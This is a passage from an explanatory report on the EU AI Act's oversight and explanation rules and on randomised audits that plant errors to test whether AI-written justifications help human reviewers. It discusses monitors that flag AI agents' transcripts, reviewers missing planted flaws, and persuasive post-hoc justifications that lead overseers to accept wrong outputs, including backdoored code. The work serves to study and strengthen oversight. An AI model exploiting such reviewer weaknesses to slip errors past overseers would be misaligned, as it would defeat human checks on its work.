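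Article 111 is a further obstacle. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this covers nearly every listed system now in use, and Article 86 may give people little they can enforce before December 2027. A bank that leaves its software largely unchanged could stay exempt for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The European Commission's answers give different dates for these exemptions, but the regulation is the binding text.)

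A weaker duty to prepare staff has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that people who use their systems had sufficient "AI literacy". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they now only have to support its development and need not guarantee any particular level.

The GDPR is therefore still the more dependable source of an explanation for someone in Europe whom an algorithm turns down today. The regulation may change too, since the Commission has proposed amending it in another part of the Omnibus package. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the security firm usd expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

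### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that duties like those in Article 14 rely on abilities people don't have. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" oversight, often supported by explanations. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. People follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart.

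Green argues that such a policy can be worse than useless. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and when something goes wrong, the official is blamed instead of the people who chose or built the system. He would require the agency to show, before using the algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

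Most of the later experiments, including those with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, support Green's view of explanations, but his claim about human ability is a little too general. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores even though they were given no explanation, probably because they had other information about the family. That is a reason to find out which reviewers can catch errors, which is close to what he proposes. Article 14 requires providers to enable effective oversight, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch mistakes.

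### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

The strongest reply to Green is that explanations have purposes other than improving a reviewer's decisions. Maxwell and Dumas say the main purpose of the GDPR's rules is to let people contest decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that without explanations people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, and the companies that make those decisions escape proper scrutiny. If a lender tells an applicant that an unpaid debt counted against her, she may know at once that the debt belongs to someone else, a benefit that experiments on how well strangers judge AI advice don't measure.

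Accountability doesn't depend on the reader's skill either. An organisation that gives a written reason is committed to it, and may lose in court if the reason turns out to be false or unlawful. Another argument for explanations is dignity. Someone who loses a home loan or a job to a decision she can't question has a legitimate complaint even if the decision was right, because the people with power over her haven't treated her as someone they owe reasons to.

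This seems right, and it is a good defence of the GDPR's right to an explanation, the American notices and Article 86. It is a much weaker defence of Article 14. A patient gains little dignity from an explanation that only her nurse reads. The nurse's job is to prevent harm, so it matters a great deal whether the explanation helps the nurse catch errors. A stored explanation might help an investigator afterwards, but that is a reason to keep records, not to show the nurse an explanation while she decides.

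Even for the person affected, an explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for the decision. If a language model composed the reason after the decision was made, an applicant may disprove it and still be refused, because something else caused the refusal. A fluent explanation could also persuade people to accept a refusal they ought to contest, just as written rationales led reviewers to accept wrong advice. A lender could check for this by auditing a sample of its refusals, some with explanations and some without, to see whether the people it had wrongly refused were still the most likely to appeal.

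## Testing whether a justification requirement helps reviewers

An organisation can test whether justifications help its reviewers by running an experiment on its own cases, though few seem to have done so. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how AI companies oversee the AI agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Outside testers have planted flaws in agents' work to see what such monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers. They propose one that would count how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the people. To judge a justification requirement, an organisation would also have to compare reviews with and without justifications.

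### A randomised audit

The audit starts with a set of outputs that the organisation has already checked, some right and some wrong. The best wrong outputs to use are actual mistakes by the system. If the audit team has to invent a mistake, it should have the system write a justification for the wrong output, as the system would in ordinary use. If the team instead changed a verdict from "low risk" to "high risk" and kept the old justification, the mismatch would reveal the error, but only to reviewers who see justifications.

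Software then randomly assigns each output to appear with or without its justification. The verdict, stated confidence and source documents stay the same. Each reviewer should get both kinds of case, so that an unusually strict reviewer affects both groups equally.

On a random half of the cases, the reviewer records her own judgment before she sees the output, so the team can count how often she changes her mind and in which direction. She doesn't do this on every case because committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. The software records whether she accepts the output and how long she takes. After a few cases in each session, she also rates how free she felt to override the system and how much the output irritated her.

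Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a similar test in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and written rationales. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores. They spotted 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

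Dong and colleagues add that raters often recognised a bad score without revising their own. Keeping one's own score is usually the right response to bad advice, so an audit should record whether the reviewer accepts the output, which a count of revisions doesn't show. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores without rationales, so it can't show what the rationales contributed.

The researchers also had to discard eight of their 34 planted errors, in some cases because experts disagreed about the correct score. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters had missed it when they worked alone. If an organisation's answer key comes from people with the same training as its reviewers, some of the outputs it lists as right may be wrong.

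### A worked example

Suppose each group contains 200 right outputs and 50 planted errors, with the following results.

| | Without justifications | With justifications | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) | +15 points (7 to 23) |
| Planted errors caught | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) | −20 points (−39 to −1) |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 76% | +8 points (0 to 16) |
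| Discernment | 30 points | 25 points | −5 points (−26 to 16) |

Reviewers caught a third fewer errors when outputs came with justifications, and organisations usually employ reviewers to catch errors. Accuracy still rose, but only because most of the outputs were right, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would adopt the requirement.

The audit can't settle whether discernment changed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a useful second reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The theory separates how well a person can tell errors from right outputs (her sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence she needs before she rejects one (her criterion). Sensitivity is

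d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Without justifications, this is 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. With them, it is −0.253 + 1.036, which is also about 0.78. On this reading, reviewers were just as able to spot errors as before but had become more reluctant to reject anything. The organisation could perhaps get the same result more cheaply by telling reviewers to give the system the benefit of the doubt. A third group that gets this instruction and no justifications would show whether that is so.

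Fifty errors per group are too few for a reliable answer. If the justification requirement lowered detection from 60% to 40%, an audit of this size would find a statistically significant fall only about half the time. With about 95 errors per group, it would find one 80% of the time. To detect a true 5-point fall in discernment as reliably, an audit would need about 1,800 planted errors and 7,000 correct outputs in each group, so most organisations should plan the audit around error detection.

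These figures treat every decision as independent. Suppose the organisation assigned each reviewer to one group, with ten reviewers per group and five planted errors per reviewer. If results from the same reviewer were even slightly correlated (0.1), the interval for error detection would widen to between −43 and +3 points, and the fall would no longer be statistically significant.

### How much a missed error can cost

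With justifications, reviewers in the example made 30 fewer needless rejections and let 10 more errors through. The requirement therefore pays only if a missed error costs less than three times as much as a needless rejection. More generally, the highest cost ratio at which it pays is

(rise in acceptance of right outputs × share of outputs that are right) ÷ (fall in error detection × share that are wrong)

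In the audit, this limit is (0.15 × 0.8) ÷ (0.20 × 0.2), or 3. The audit team set the share of wrong outputs at 20%, and the organisation should replace that figure with the share in ordinary work. If that share is 5% and reviewers behave as they did in the audit, the limit rises to about 14. If it is 1%, the limit rises to about 74.

The ratio depends on the work. A reviewer who needlessly rejects AI-written code may waste an hour of someone's time, but if she accepts code with a hidden backdoor, the company may lose its customers' data, so even a limit of 74 could be too low to justify the requirement. With sepsis alerts, rejecting a right alert may be the worse mistake, because it can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness, while acting on a wrong one often means some unnecessary tests and antibiotics. Giving fluids to a patient like Hart's would be much more harmful than that,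 so a hospital may need different limits for different patients.

The time spent reading justifications also affects the limit. Suppose a justification adds 30 seconds to each of the 250 cases and a needless rejection wastes ten minutes. Reviewers then save 300 minutes on rejections but spend 125 minutes reading. Dividing the remaining 175 minutes by the ten extra missed errors gives 17.5 minutes per error, which is 1.75 times what a needless rejection wastes. The limit therefore falls from 3 to 1.75.

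The limit of 3 is also very uncertain. Even if the gain on right outputs is exactly as measured, the limit could range from about 60, if the true fall in error detection is 1 point, to about 1.5, if it is 39 points. An organisation that thinks a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless rejection would need a larger audit before it could decide.

### Lessons from airport screening and crime laboratories

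Airports have long used planted test items. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged about a third unrealistic, often because the object was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images with the threat inside a bag.

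Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. But screeners who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test, so comparisons between screeners are still useful. In an AI audit, the difference between the two groups should likewise be more trustworthy than either group's catch rate, provided the planted errors look equally artificial with and without justifications.

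The kinds of error planted in an audit also matter. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may do better, but omissions are a particular worry for a justification requirement because an argument for an output is unlikely to include what the system left out. An audit without planted omissions could make justifications look safer than they are.

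Planted items can also change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a rare T or a rare O. Some also got extra trials that always contained one of the two letters. They became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but no better at finding the other. Reviewers who keep seeing planted arithmetic slips may likewise get better at finding arithmetic slips but not other errors.

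### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If a system is usually right, an audit in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong will therefore tend to overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch in normal use.

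*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. An audit team should therefore avoid telling reviewers the correct answer after each case.

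Planting errors at a realistic rate requires many cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 50 errors per group require 5,000 cases per group. A sensible compromise is to run the main audit at a high error rate, then plant a few errors over several months of ordinary work to see how far detection drops. The effect of justifications could also change at the lower rate, because reviewers who hardly ever reject anything have little room to become more agreeable.

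Planted items are better for measuring reviewers' performance than for permanently improving it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), an earlier team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) simulated breast cancer screening and found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

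### Reviewers who know about the test

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) makes this point about forensic examiners, whose proficiency tests are usually labelled as tests and may overstate their accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead slips test cases into the ordinary workload of six of its sections. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the test cases would resemble real ones.

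Keeping a test secret is difficult. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests airport screeners by sending people through checkpoints with forbidden items. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that screeners at 40 airports did worse when outside contractors ran these tests than when local staff did. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. An organisation that audits AI review has an advantage, because software can plant a test output without using a tester whom reviewers might recognise.

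An organisation can tell reviewers in advance that some outputs will contain planted errors without revealing which ones. This is fairer than keeping the audit secret, and it applies equally to both groups. It may still make reviewers suspicious of everything, especially if they expect punishment for a missed error, and that would raise their rate of needless rejections. GAO also reports that TSA changed its annual skills test after screeners complained that parts of it caused unnecessary anxiety and affected their performance. An organisation testing a justification requirement should promise not to use the results against individuals.

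*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a version of this idea as an option for organisations that use AI. It suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. In live work, software must withdraw a planted output before anyone acts on it. A hospital would do better to use past patients' records, although nurses would then know that no patient's life depended on their answer.

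Real errors that surface later are a useful check on these tests because they are certain to be realistic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which outputs people had reviewed, what defects turned up afterwards, how severe they were and how long they took to find. This record would omit any errors that nobody has found yet. Weaknesses also need to be fixed once they are found. GAO's later *Aviation Security* report (2019) found that TSA had improved its undercover tests but still needed to address the vulnerabilities they revealed.

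### What different results suggest

If the audit goes badly, its pattern of results can suggest a cause and a remedy. The organisation should then test the remedy in the same way.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Change to try | Result that would show it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers move away from outputs mainly when the advice is bare and forceful | Reactance | Milder wording, a one-line reason and an override that needs no approval | Reviewers move away just as often |
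| Acceptance falls as reviewers handle more outputs | Burden | Fewer outputs per person, or advice only where it is likely to help | Acceptance of right outputs still falls during a shift, or reviewers catch fewer errors |
| Justifications raise acceptance of right and wrong outputs about equally | Persuasion | Evidence the reviewer can check, in place of an argument | The gap between the two acceptance rates doesn't widen |

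To detect reactance, the audit needs forceful and mild versions of each output, each with and without a reason. Reviewers' recorded first judgments then show how many began with the system's answer but abandoned it after seeing the advice. The team should compare this number with how many reviewers changed their minds without advice. Ratings of felt freedom help to identify the cause of any backfire. If a reason reduces the backfire but reviewers feel no freer, they were probably responding to the information in it. If reviewers feel freer but accept more wrong outputs, the milder version has made the work more pleasant but the oversight worse. Experiments on AI advice have found little backfire, so it is probably the pattern an organisation is least likely to see.

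To test for the effect of burden, a team has to randomise the order of cases. Otherwise, a fall in acceptance late in the day might only mean that the hard cases arrive then. Wolczynski and colleagues found that acceptance can fall even when all the advice is sound. The most direct remedy is to give reviewers a manageable caseload, as the ICO tells organisations to do. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that high volume can also push reviewers towards approving work without really checking it. Acceptance would then rise during the shift as error detection fell, and a team that looked only for falling acceptance would miss the problem.

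The worked example fits persuasion best, since acceptance rose by 15 points for right outputs and 20 for wrong ones. Showing source documents or an opposing case instead of a one-sided argument might help. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, another change for systems that combine several kinds of data, such as photographs and specifications. The system would show its separate verdicts only when they conflict, and would explain the conflict and what it means for reliability.

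The audit team should also record what reviewers look at. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who got explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations, but accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The researchers concluded that the explanations had served as reassurance. If an audit finds the same pattern, and reviewers accept both right and wrong outputs as often as before, the requirement isn't helping them decide, even if they say they like it.
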